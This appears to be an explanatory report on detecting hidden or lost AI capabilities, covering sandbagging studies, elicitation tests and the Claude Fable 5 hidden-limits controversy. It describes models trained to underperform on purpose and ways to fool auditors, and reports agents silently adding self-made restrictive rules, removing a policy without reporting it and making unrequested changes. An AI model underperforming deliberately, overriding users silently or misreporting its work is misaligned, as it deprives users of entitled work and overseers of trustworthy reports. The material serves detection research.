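Forgotten facts sometimes return without retraining on them. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two sets of invented people, then on new people whose answers resembled only those of the second set. Recall of the first set collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new people continued, then slowly declined and did not recover again.

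The researchers traced this to two separate processes. Early in training, the model's internal representations of all the old facts move in the same direction, towards answers that are common in the new data. The representations keep their positions relative to one another, so the model still stores the facts but gives the wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts, the shared shift shrinks and some old answers return. Meanwhile, small changes to each fact's representation build up and do lasting damage. When the researchers subtracted the shared shift in a model trained on invented biographies, the collapse disappeared.

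An accidental loss can therefore be mostly reversible or mostly permanent, depending on the new training data and how long the training lasted. If a developer releases an update soon after the collapse, the model may seem to have lost a skill it still has.

### Experiments with deliberately hidden skills

Researchers can check an elicitation method by hiding a skill in a model themselves and seeing whether the method recovers it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The password let them confirm that the skill was still there. They then tried to recover it without the password, as an outside tester would have to.

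The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made this harder by adding models with no hidden skills. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team prepared five models and another had to work out which were underperforming, and on which tasks. Two models had hidden skills. Cedar, a Llama model with 70 billion weights, imitated an 8-billion-weight Llama on many kinds of task. Oak underperformed only on security puzzles that involve finding a piece of text hidden in a computer system. Two of the three harmless models had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages while reasoning.

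In 160 person-hours, without permission to train the models, the testers classified only one of the five correctly. They concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". They also put a 95% probability on Yew underperforming, but Yew was a copy of the ordinary 8-billion-weight Llama with extra layers that did nothing. They had expected a model that looked larger to be more capable. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they got two right.

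These results come from a hard test of the methods, because the first team was trying to fool the second. In a trial round with simpler models, the testers caught one of the two underperforming models by reading its answers and flagged none of the harmless ones. A developer that restricts a skill without trying to disguise it should be easier to catch than Cedar's makers.

### Better prompts and more attempts

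The tests that need the least access change only the prompt. If a prompt brings the skill back, the model still has it, unless the prompt itself supplied the skill. In Greenblatt and colleagues' translation example, the prompt may ask the model to imitate a professional translator but may not include a French dictionary.

A model that fails a task with one basic prompt may still have the skill, because prompts, tools and other aids can greatly affect its performance. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR in which better elicitation made a much larger difference than changing model versions on certain tasks that required a model to act over many steps.

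A prompt that raises a model's score isn't strong evidence that the model was hiding a skill. In the auditing games, the testers tried worked examples and 16 other system prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly. Many of these helped the harmless models as much as the underperforming ones, and Cedar typically gained less than Yew. Oak gained 8 points on the security puzzles, but the testers had so many false alarms that this was of little use. An investigator should at least compare a promising prompt with an unrelated one of similar length, and try both on the old version of the model too.

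More attempts can reveal a skill that has become unreliable. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose the old version solved a programming problem 60% of the time and the new one solves it 10% of the time. If the new version makes 20 attempts, there is about an 88% chance that at least one will be correct, and a correct program shows that it can still do the work. This test works only for tasks where a lucky guess is unlikely to be right. On a four-option question, random guessing gives at least one correct answer in 20 attempts 99.7% of the time.

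Even if all 20 attempts fail, the skill may still be there, because a model that consistently imitates a weaker one can fail every time. Consistent failure also limits reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts and so needs some to occur. Greenblatt and colleagues found that simple versions of reinforcement learning recovered most of a hidden skill when the model had reasonably good attempts to start from.

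### Training on a few examples

Fine-tuning, a short round of further training on chosen examples, is a much stronger test. For programming and maths, Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered most of the hidden performance with a single good example. They needed a few hundred examples for multiple-choice questions, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information. Training on examples for one locked skill sometimes unlocked others, even those with different passwords.

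The examples have to be good. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weak model, the locked models ended up below their hidden level of skill no matter how many examples they received. Even good examples didn't fully restore the ability to explain mistakes in code.

In the auditing games, training on one correct demonstration of a task restored every hidden skill. This is how the testers finally caught Cedar. They had no time to try it on Oak's security puzzles, but in a later test it raised Oak's score by about 35 points. The password had raised the score by only 13, so much of the gain was probably ordinary improvement. This means testers can't reliably infer how much a developer hid from the size of a recovery.

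Harmless models improved too. One gained 10 points on hard science questions, so the testers wrongly continued to suspect it. The method also made large gains more likely, because the testers trained each model on the same example many times and kept the version that scored highest on the test. Most models reached nearly 100% on noughts and crosses, because the computer opponent always played the same way and a model could copy the moves in the demonstration.

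Giving the old version the same training is a useful control. Suppose the old version scores 80% and the new one 60%, and one demonstration raises the new one to 78%. If the same demonstration raises the old version to 90%, the gap has shrunk only from 20 points to 12, so most of the loss remains even though the new version nearly matches the old one's original score.

The testers also tried training on one task and testing on another. A science demonstration raised Cedar's score on the security puzzles by 17 points. Demonstrations from other subjects did not change Oak's score on those puzzles, and the testers wrongly became less suspicious of it, so a test of one narrow skill should include examples of that skill.

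### Disturbing the weights

Someone who can edit the weights can add small random numbers to them, called noise. This should usually make a healthy model worse. If a model is suppressing a skill, however, the noise may disrupt the suppression before it does much damage to the skill. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tested models at about 100 strengths of noise, five times each, and calculated

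improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise.

A Mistral model answering ordinary science questions had a ratio of 1.07 when told to do well and 2.44 when told to do badly. A password-locked model's ratio on maths problems was 5.0 without the password and 1.0 with it. A simple classifier using only these ratios distinguished underperforming models from normal ones with 96.2% accuracy, including on models left out of its training.

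The ratio can exaggerate how much skill returns. The highest ratio, 10.3, came from a model told to answer science questions wrongly. Scores can't exceed 100%, so this model must have scored below 10% before noise was added, much worse than guessing. On four-option questions, noise that only made its answers random would have raised its score to about 25%, at least 2.5 times the original. Taking the best of hundreds of noisy runs also pushes the ratio above 1 for most healthy models.

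Noise worked much less well in the auditing games. Taylor and colleagues tried it after the contest and found an average ratio of 1.09 on tasks where a model was underperforming and 1.04 where it wasn't. Cedar's score sometimes rose with noise even after the researchers supplied the password. Noise may have worked better earlier because those models were following an instruction to do badly, whereas Cedar had learned to imitate a weaker model.

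A newer method switches off selected attention heads, the components that carry information between different parts of a text. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compared the heads' activity when a model was trying to answer correctly and when a prompt encouraged it to answer wrongly. They then switched off heads whose links to related heads had weakened most. In four models, this recovered more of the suppressed performance than switching off randomly chosen heads did on average. It lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the model was answering honestly. But choosing the heads required comparing honest and suppressed behaviour in the same model, and an investigator who has only the weakened model may have no honest behaviour to compare.

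### Patterns in the wrong answers

An investigator can also look at how a model fails without trying to restore the skill. *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to reach chosen lower scores by imitating a smaller one. On multiple-choice questions, the weakened model increasingly answered "D". At the lowest scores, 97% of its new errors were "D" answers, whereas the smaller model spread its answers evenly. When the two had the same overall accuracy, the weakened model solved 41% of the hardest third of questions, compared with 15% for the smaller one.

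Such patterns could help distinguish an artificially low score from a weaker model's, but they don't reveal intent. The researchers wanted their model to imitate the smaller one, and the preference for "D" was an accident of the training. Other training could have a similar side effect. The patterns are also unreliable. When the task was to use software tools, the weakened model's mistakes closely matched the smaller model's. Someone who knows about the letter check can also make the pattern less obvious.

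A score well below what guessing would give is more informative. Cacioli's *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows this idea from the tests psychologists use to detect faked memory loss. Someone who doesn't know the answers should score about as well as chance, so a much lower score suggests that they know the right answers and are avoiding them. If the correct letters are evenly spread, guessing on 200 four-option questions gives about 50 right answers, and would give 20 or fewer less than once in a million tests.

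When Gan and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to perform at a small fraction of their ability, each got only 1.2% right. Cacioli found that small models told to do badly tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. In Cacioli's *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), a Llama model put 58% of its answers on options E and F. A normal-looking score therefore doesn't rule out suppression. A shifted answer key can also produce a score far below chance, so the key needs checking first.

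### Removing a skill for good

A developer that wants a model to lack certain knowledge can remove the relevant text before pre-training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by filtering out text about biology that could be used for both medicine and weapons. The resulting models kept their general abilities but did poorly on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge. They resisted relearning it even after as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens. By comparison, a single example was often enough to unlock Greenblatt and colleagues' programming and maths models.

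Filtering happens before pre-training, so it can explain why a newly built model lacks a skill its predecessor had, but not why the skill vanished in an update that only added post-training to the same base model. Even in a new model, the gap may be accidental, since the developer may have changed its data sources for unrelated reasons and ended up with less text on the subject.

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a trained model. Greenblatt and colleagues cite growing evidence that many unlearning techniques only hide the knowledge. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) examines whether it returns after further training, new prompts, worked examples or a reduction in numerical precision. A skill that a developer suppresses with shallow unlearning may come back as easily as one lost to spurious forgetting, while the result of thorough unlearning may look like permanent damage.

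### What a recovery can prove

Each test result fits both accidental and deliberate causes.

| Result | How it could happen by accident | How it could happen on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A different prompt restores the skill | Training changed the usual format, length or style of answers | The developer told or trained the model to hold back on the subject |
| Some of many attempts succeed | Training made the skill less reliable | The developer trained the model to do worse, but not every time |
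| A few training examples restore it | Spurious forgetting, or a gain that any model would make | The developer hid the skill or used shallow unlearning |
| Noise raises the score | Luck over many noisy runs, or a model that was never at its best | The noise disrupted a learned habit of underperforming |
| The score is far below guessing | A faulty answer key or a misread format | The developer told or trained the model to avoid right answers |
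| Nothing restores the skill | Long training overwrote it, the new data lacked it, or the tests were too weak | The developer filtered the data or used thorough unlearning |

If a skill returns after light training, the model had probably kept most of it. This rules out complete erasure, but it barely changes the odds that the loss was deliberate. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that the developer hid the skill. If light training restores 95% of hidden skills and 90% of accidentally lost ones, a recovery raises that chance only to 21%. These rates are invented, but one demonstration restored every hidden skill in the auditing games, and Zheng and colleagues recovered at least 96% accuracy after an accidental loss.

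If a skill returns only after training on that exact skill, as Oak's did, that is at best a reason to look for other evidence of whether the loss was deliberate. Spurious forgetting sometimes reverses after training on unrelated tasks, and Cedar's broad underperformance did too, but none of these studies compared a narrow deliberate restriction with an equally narrow accidental loss.

### What a customer can test

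Customers of a closed model can change the prompt, add worked examples, make more attempts and count how often the model picks each letter on multiple-choice questions. They can also run the same tests on the old version if it is still available. Only the developer, or an evaluator it gives access to, can add noise to the weights, switch off attention heads or look at the model's internal activity.

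A customer can fine-tune the model only if the developer sells fine-tuning for the exact version under suspicion. Even then, the developer runs the training on its own servers and can reject some of the examples, so an attempt to recover the skill may fail because of the service's rules rather than the model. If a classifier blocks the subject before a request reaches the model, a customer can learn little from tests about what the weights contain.

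Customers can also ask a model whether it is holding back, but the answer is poor evidence because a model may confess falsely. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes a test that put 11 yes-or-no questions about deliberate underperformance to ordinary models that had not been trained to underperform. One Llama model wrongly answered yes to three questions and a smaller one to six, while three models from other families made no false confessions.

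Anyone with enough computing power can run all of these tests on an open-weight model, usually on both the original and updated weights. For a closed model, a practical first step is to give both versions the same three relevant solved examples before each task, then repeat the test with three unrelated examples of similar length. If only the relevant examples close the gap between the versions, the new one can still do the work when shown how, and the customer can include those examples in prompts in the meantime.

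## Recognising limits placed on particular skills

Claude Fable 5 is the clearest known case of capability withholding, because Anthropic itself described the model's hidden limits and then publicly changed them.

### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organisations, and Fable 5, which has the same weights but more safeguards, went to everyone. The launch announcement named three subjects on which an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead of Fable: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to distil Claude into a competing model. Anthropic calls this a fallback and said users would see a notice each time it happened.

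Anthropic left a fourth subject out of the announcement and described it only in the system card. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the passage, which concerned "frontier LLM development", or work on the most advanced language models. Its examples were building pre-training pipelines, building systems that train a model across many chips, and designing machine-learning chips. Fable would still answer these requests, but less effectively, and the user would see no notice. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The passage gave no estimate of how much worse the answers would be.

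People learned about the limits from a passage in which Anthropic described them. Willison credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to the passage, and *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, The Decoder's launch coverage, mentioned the hidden limits. According to Goldman, the backlash began within hours and centred on the passage. The critics were reacting to Anthropic's description rather than to a measured drop in quality. Without the passage, users could have discovered the limits only from the answers.

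Anthropic gave three examples of how it would weaken them. One was to modify the prompt, meaning that software changes the request before the model reads it. The software might, for example, add a line asking for general advice only.

Another was to use steering vectors, which alter the model's internal activity while it works on an answer. At each stage of the calculation, this activity is a long list of numbers, h. Researchers often make a steering vector, v, by subtracting the model's average activity on one kind of text from its average on another, such as vague and detailed explanations. The software then replaces h with

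h + a × v,

where a sets the strength of the push.

The remaining method was parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A common form adds the product of two thin tables of numbers to one large table of original weights. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million weights, while two thin tables that are eight numbers wide together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. A service can apply the extra weights only to flagged requests.

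All three methods leave the main weights unchanged, so neither a hash of those weights nor a one-token test would reveal the limits.

A crude limit might be easy to notice. In the revised system card, Anthropic wrote that early prototypes of the limit had made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, in a way that resembled distress. With the version it launched, the model showed no more apparent distress than it did without the limit, so users couldn't have relied on visibly broken reasoning to detect it.

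### Reasons, objections and reversal

Anthropic's main stated reason was that Claude might help other developers build powerful systems with similar risks but weaker safeguards. It admitted it was unsure how serious this danger was, and noted that its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models. After the backlash, it also cited national security as a reason. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that Claude shouldn't help adversaries catch up.

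In a statement reproduced by Willison, Anthropic said it kept the limits secret because people can probe a visible safeguard, so a company needs time to make it robust. A hidden safeguard can cover a narrower range of requests, which let Anthropic launch sooner and catch very few harmless requests by mistake.

Secrecy did have that advantage, and Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms after the change. But without a notice, a researcher may lose weeks of work before realising they should switch to another model.

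Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, made a similar objection in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, calling a model that silently becomes less intelligent "categorically misaligned". Lambert no longer trusted Fable for building models. Lambert also asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier, as it had for biology, and thought the inconsistency made the policy look like a way to protect the company's lead. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, wrote that the policy would strengthen the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly.

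Other critics objected to the limit itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would increase its power without stopping the frontier from advancing. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, feared the limits would hold back AI work on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, disagrees with these critics. It accepts that Anthropic has legitimate reasons to keep others from building frontier models with Fable, even if some of those reasons are competitive, but calls the original policy a serious mistake.

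Anthropic apologised on 10 June, promised to make the limits visible, and published a revised system card on 11 June. In November, while answering users who accused Claude of sabotaging machine-learning projects, an Anthropic employee said that the hidden safeguards had run for the first two days after launch, according to KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026).

After the change, the limit remained but was no longer secret. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 now answered flagged requests and the user saw a notice. In the API, if the customer had turned on automatic fallback, another model answered and the response recorded this. Otherwise, the API blocked the request and returned a reason. Anyone who keeps these records can count the affected requests, which makes an investigator's job much easier.

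### Why a general test would miss the hidden limits

If a limit affects 0.03% of traffic, a random sample of 10,000 requests contains three affected ones on average and has a 5% chance of containing none. Even if the limit turned every affected answer from right to wrong, the overall score would fall by only 0.03 percentage points. If the two versions disagreed on 15% of questions, detecting that drop would require giving both about 13 million questions.

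The average is also a poor measure of how much the limit affects particular customers. Suppose all the weakened answers go to organisations that make up 0.1% of customers. If these organisations each send an average number of requests, the limit affects 30% of their requests. If they send ten times the average, it affects 3%. A company that builds language models could therefore have a serious problem while nearly every other customer truthfully reported that Fable worked well.

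Ordinary coding tests don't help much either. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software repair tasks, Anthropic measured 80.3% for Mythos 5 and 80% for Fable 5. Few of those tasks are likely to involve building a system to train a frontier model.

A test can miss a restricted subject even when it covers a closely related one. In KernelBench-Mega, models write kernels, the small programs that run calculations on a graphics chip. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reported in July that Fable's program ran 18.71 times as fast as an optimised baseline, compared with 14.4 times for Opus 4.8's. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, but the figures come from the benchmark's public leaderboard. If Opus 4.8 had taken over the task, Fable's entry would probably not have been 30% faster than Opus's own, so the limits don't seem to have affected Fable's result. But Anthropic's examples of restricted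 subjects included designing chips, not writing fast programs for existing ones. A single good result also doesn't show how Fable usually performs.

### A targeted comparison

A better test compares tasks inside the suspected area with control tasks outside it. The investigator gets four scores by running both sets on the suspect version and on a reference, which can be an older version or an otherwise identical version without restrictions.

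The investigator defines the area from the developer's description or the wording of the complaint, then writes matched pairs of tasks, one inside the area and one outside it. If the area is systems that train models across many chips, the inside task might be to find out why a program that trains a language model on 64 processors keeps stalling. The outside task might be to find out why a weather simulation stalls on 64 processors. Both require the model to trace messages between processors, and the same kind of automatic check can grade them. All the tasks should be ordinary, legitimate work. A test of limits on biology, for example, doesn't need dangerous questions, since broad limits affect harmless ones too.

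Suppose the investigator writes 200 tasks of each kind and gets these invented results.

| | Reference | Suspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the suspected area | 62% | 40% | −22 points |
| Outside it | 69% | 70% | +1 point |

The excess loss is the fall inside the area minus the fall outside it:

excess loss = (62 − 40) − (69 − 70) = 23 points.

The subtraction removes anything that affects both kinds of task equally. To find the uncertainty, the investigator combines the errors of all four scores:

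standard error = √((0.62 × 0.38 + 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.69 × 0.31 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 200) ≈ 6.7 points.

The 95% confidence interval is about 10 to 36 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But its true size could be anywhere from less than half to about one and a half times the measured value.

Giving both versions the same tasks narrows the interval, as it does in a simple comparison. Suppose that, inside the area, the suspect version fails 52 tasks that the reference solved and solves 8 that the reference failed, while outside the area those counts are 10 and 12. The scores are the same as before, but the standard error falls to 4.3 points and the interval becomes 15 to 31 points.

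To plan such a test, the investigator can use

shared tasks in each area = 7.84 × (disagreement inside + disagreement outside) / (excess loss)².

If the versions' results differ on 15% of tasks in both areas, the test needs about 240 tasks in each area for an 80% chance of detecting an excess loss of 10 points. This is twice as many as a simple comparison needs to detect a fall of the same size, because the test has to measure two changes.

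A difference in difficulty between the inside and outside tasks can look like a limit on a skill. If all the inside tasks were hard and all the outside tasks easy, the cut from high to medium effort in the earlier invented example would look like an excess loss of about 13 points in the suspected area. The investigator can prevent this by pairing inside and outside tasks that the reference solves about equally often in a separate pilot run.

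An average loss can also hide how a limit works:

average loss = share of tasks affected × average loss on those tasks.

An average loss of 23 points could mean that every task became somewhat harder, or that half the tasks lost 46 points and the rest lost nothing. Ten attempts at each task would help to distinguish these, since a classifier that flags only some tasks should not affect scores on the others. A limit is also harder to detect when the area is drawn too widely. If the limit covers a tenth of the chosen tasks and lowers the score on each by 40 points, the average loss is only 4 points, and by the formula, detecting it takes nearly 1,500 shared tasks in each area.

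Someone who had prepared such tasks in advance could have run all 800 attempts while Fable's hidden limits were active. Anthropic has since replaced those limits, so researchers could now measure how much damage they did only from answers saved at the time.

### Unrestricted twins

An unrestricted version of the same model is usually a better reference than an older version, which can differ in many ways. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so if they run under the same conditions, any real difference between them must come from the safeguards.

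Anthropic's own results include one such comparison. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, and each version attempted every task five times. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. In 20.9% of Fable's attempts, a safeguard stopped the model and Opus 4.8 finished the task. If the other attempts succeeded as often as they would have with Mythos, the affected ones lost

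3.7 / 0.209 ≈ 18 points.

That loss is surprisingly large, since Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% on the whole test, only about 5 points below Mythos. Opus may be unusually weak at the kinds of task that trigger the safeguards, or changing models partway through a task may lower the score. With only 89 tasks, part of the gap could also be due to chance.

The tester's settings can change how severe a limit looks. When Anthropic ran its cybersecurity tests with blocking instead of fallback, Fable made no progress. With fallback, it performed about as well as Opus 4.8. The blocking result shows how well the classifiers catch cybersecurity requests, while the fallback result is closer to what a customer gets in the app.

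Few outsiders can use a twin, however. Anthropic at first gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners. Comparing a model with its twin also reveals only the safeguards that the developer removed from the twin. At launch, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as Fable 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. It also planned a version for biology researchers that would drop the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. Comparing that version with ordinary Fable would isolate the limits on biology and chemistry. It is unclear from either description whether the limits on AI development also applied to the less restricted versions. If they did, comparing Fable with Mythos would not have revealed them.

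Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as another pair in September, followed by Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two 5.2 models differ only in that Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity.

### Limits set during training

With version 5.2, Anthropic also limited some skills during training. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes the launch announcement, in which the company said it had taken steps to limit advances in the research skills that could most directly speed up AI development. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 perform at about the level of Opus 5.5, a less advanced Claude model, in areas such as writing faster kernels and improving the design of language models. Anthropic said the changes didn't affect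 coding, hardware development or traditional machine-learning research, and that it doesn't alter these skills while serving the model. A few related topics, including kernels for some unusual chips, trigger a visible fallback to Opus 5.

Comparing a model with its twin won't reveal a limit like this, because both versions have it. Suppose Fable and Mythos would each have solved 70% of a set of kernel tasks, but the limit reduces both to 55%. The difference between them is zero, and adding more tasks won't expose the limit. The investigator needs a reference model whose weights don't contain it.

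An older version may serve, though it might not show a fall. Anthropic said it had limited advances, which could leave a skill where it was while others improved. In another invented example, an older version solves 54% of kernel tasks and the new one solves 55%. On matched tasks outside the area, the score rises from 60% to 72%. The excess loss is

(54 − 55) − (60 − 72) = 11 points,

even though the new version isn't worse at anything. No customer would have a reason to complain of a decline.

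A missing improvement is weaker evidence of a deliberate limit than a fall of the same size, because models rarely improve evenly across skills. The developer may have added more training material on other subjects, or the older version may already have been close to the highest possible score. Anthropic's statement is what shows that the limit on Fable 5.2 was deliberate.

An outsider can still check whether the limit is as narrow as Anthropic says by testing Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 on three sets of tasks: the restricted areas, traditional machine-learning research, and unrelated technical work. If the announcement is accurate, the two models should score about the same in the restricted areas, and Fable should lead by about its usual margin in the other two sets. The limit would be stronger than announced if Fable scored far below Opus 5.5 on kernel tasks, and wider than announced if its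 lead also disappeared in traditional research.

Public benchmark results don't yet settle this. Breunig points out that Fable 5.2 scores below GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, on ARIBench, which measures AI development skills. This fits the announced limit, but GLM-5.3 could just be better at that kind of work. Comparing the same two models on matched tasks in another subject would make the result easier to interpret.

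The timing of a loss of skill can help show whether a limit is in the weights or in the service. A limit set in training arrives with a new model and affects every customer who uses it, whereas a limit in the service can start on any day and apply to only some accounts. If a model suddenly gets worse at one subject while its snapshot stays the same, the cause is probably in the service.

A developer may also choose not to train a model for a particular skill. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic wrote that it had not optimised the model for cybersecurity, and that any such skill probably came from general ability. Sonnet 5 is much weaker than Mythos 5 at cybersecurity tasks. The developer didn't lower anything, so this isn't capability withholding, but the scores could look much like those of a model whose developer had filtered its training data or used unlearning. Comparing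 Sonnet 5 with Mythos 5 on cybersecurity alone also wouldn't separate a narrow weakness from a general difference between the two models.

### Signs of a limit and their innocent causes

Each sign of a targeted limit has at least one innocent explanation that an investigator can check.

| Sign | Innocent cause | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| The model gets worse at one subject but not at similar tasks | Training for another purpose damaged the skill | Find out whether the loss arrived with new weights, and look for damage to other skills |
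| It improves at everything except one subject | The new training data had little on that subject, or the old score was near the maximum | Use harder tasks and compare several earlier versions |
| Its answers on one subject match an older model's in quality and style | A routing fault sent some requests to that model | See whether the same thing happens on other subjects |
| Customers with special access get better answers | They have a newer version or a higher effort setting | Repeat the tasks with the same version and settings |
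| Its answers on one subject become vague, with no notice | The system prompt now asks for short answers | Compare the length and detail of answers outside the subject |
| Harmless requests near a restricted subject get weaker answers | A cautious classifier flagged them by mistake | Look for a fallback notice or a refusal reason |
| The model makes damaging changes that nobody requested | It guessed wrongly at what the user wanted | Give the reference the same project and instructions |

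Safeguards flag harmless requests often enough to matter. At launch, Anthropic set Fable 5 to fall back for most requests about biology and chemistry, and acknowledged that the safeguards would catch some harmless ones. It reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the share could be far higher for a chemistry teacher. The limit is deliberate, but Anthropic isn't trying to give the teacher worse answers.

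Changes that nobody requested can look especially suspicious because the user may find them long after the model made them. When Breunig used Claude for experiments with an unfamiliar kind of model, Claude would change many settings in the next run after an offhand remark or question, without mentioning it. Breunig then had to find the changes and repeat the work. GPT and GLM models caused similar trouble, as did models with their safety training removed. Instructions to change one thing at a time largely solved the problem.

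Breunig gives no failure counts, so the evidence is informal. But a limit that Anthropic placed on Claude couldn't explain the same behaviour in GPT and GLM. If a reference model without the suspected limit damages a project as often as the suspect version does, the limit probably isn't the cause.

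## Judging whether the loss was intended

In late November 2026, several developers accused Anthropic of making Claude sabotage their work. Anthropic had admitted June's hidden limits and explained the spring's Claude Code faults, but it denies the November accusations. Outsiders therefore have to judge intent from incomplete evidence.

### The accusations of November 2026

Pietro Schirano, the chief executive of MagicPath, started the dispute on 24 November by writing on X that Claude models will "try to sabotage the work at every stage". *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Schirano meant machine-learning research and had built an add-on called "DoNotSabotage" that sends such work to OpenAI's Astra or Google's Neon. The post drew nearly 3 million views but included no test of the claim. Three days later, Breunig had not seen any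 of the accusers release a full trace (a complete record of what the model did) or an experiment others could repeat.

MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026) describes a comparison by a developer who posts as Astropulse. It showed an image model built with Claude and trained for 24,000 steps beside one built with Gemini Neon and trained for 4,000. Astropulse then had Neon audit other projects and reported that Claude had "spiked every codebase it touched". Removing Claude's changes supposedly made the programs run 1.6 times faster.

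The comparison has only one project on each side, and the second attempt may have benefited from lessons learned in the first. The audit is weak evidence too, because almost any working program contains something to fix, and an auditor that knows its client suspects sabotage may describe ordinary clumsiness as sabotage. A fairer audit would give Neon 20 unlabeled projects, ten built with Claude and ten with other models. Finding sabotage in nine of Claude's projects and eight of the others would mean little. If the counts were nine and one, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 0.1% of the time.

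Jake Kozloski, the founder of the dating service Keeper AI, complained about a product rather than research, writing that Claude had "silently added rules" to ignore users' stated skin-tone preferences and had intentionally damaged a model that estimates IQ. Kozloski also posted timestamped "receipts". As Pearl describes them, a Claude agent makes a rule that contradicts the company's request, seems to agree to add a policy on race, then removes the policy without reporting it. If that account is accurate, Claude overrode its user without saying so, which is a serious failure whatever the cause, but the receipts don't show that Anthropic intended it.

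Other complaints in the same argument were about different things. Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of Epic Games, called the behaviour "terrible" and said it had interrupted work on set theory. According to Faisal (2026), in *Developers Accuse Claude of Quietly Sabotaging Their Research*, Sweeney later said he was criticising Anthropic's safeguard against distillation, which the company had announced in June.

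### What Anthropic denied

Edwin Arbus, a spokesperson for Anthropic, answered Schirano the next day. Arbus wrote that "we don't degrade answers about AI research at serving time", which is when the model answers customers. He也 said that Anthropic had limited some of Fable 5.2's research skills in training. In a longer post on 27 November, Arbus wrote that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work".

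The first denial covers only AI research, so it doesn't apply to a dating service. To be true, it must also exclude the visible fallbacks that pass a few topics to an older model. The second denial is compatible with the training limits only if making a model less skilled doesn't count as sabotage. That distinction is reasonable, since writing mediocre kernels is different from secretly breaking them, but it may not matter to a customer with a slow program. Anthropic's statement in April that it never intentionally degrades its models depended on a similar choice of words. An investigator should write down exactly what a denial rules out before giving it any weight.

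Arbus suggested that some of the reports were cases of "overcaution", in which Claude too rigidly follows rules it made for itself during a long task. For example, a user might ask Claude to be careful with personal data while it fixes one file, and Claude writes "do not use data about appearance" in its notes. Hours later, after the harness has condensed the conversation, the rule remains without the reason for it, and Claude deletes a feature the user wanted. Arbus advised users to ask Claude to review and remove such rules.

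Overcaution fits Kozloski's account fairly well, because the receipts reportedly include a self-made rule. It doesn't explain why Astropulse's programs ran slowly. Arbus said only that "some reports" looked like overcaution and gave no count. If the overcaution comes from post-training, it is a training side effect.

Kozloski's case has another possible explanation. Breunig notes that some of the reports concern choices about privacy, copyright and regulation, where Claude falls back on the values it learned in training. Anthropic may have intended Claude to be wary of sorting people by race, but not to remove a feature secretly.

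*Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) cites the system card for Mythos 5.2 as reporting that the model quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. This could account for some complaints, since a project whose experiments never ran can look sabotaged. But showing a decline would also require an earlier model's rate on the same tests. The figure can't show intent either, because a model might quit if it judged the task hopeless, misread its instructions, or had learned in training to avoid such work.

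### What would separate the explanations

The explanations lead to different expectations about when the trouble appears and what the logs contain.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Secret limit at serving time | Worse answers on one subject, perhaps from a particular day or on some accounts | Present the same code as a language model and as a weather model |
| Announced training limit | Results like those of Opus 5.5 on kernels and language-model design, from the first day | Give Opus 5.5 the same tasks |
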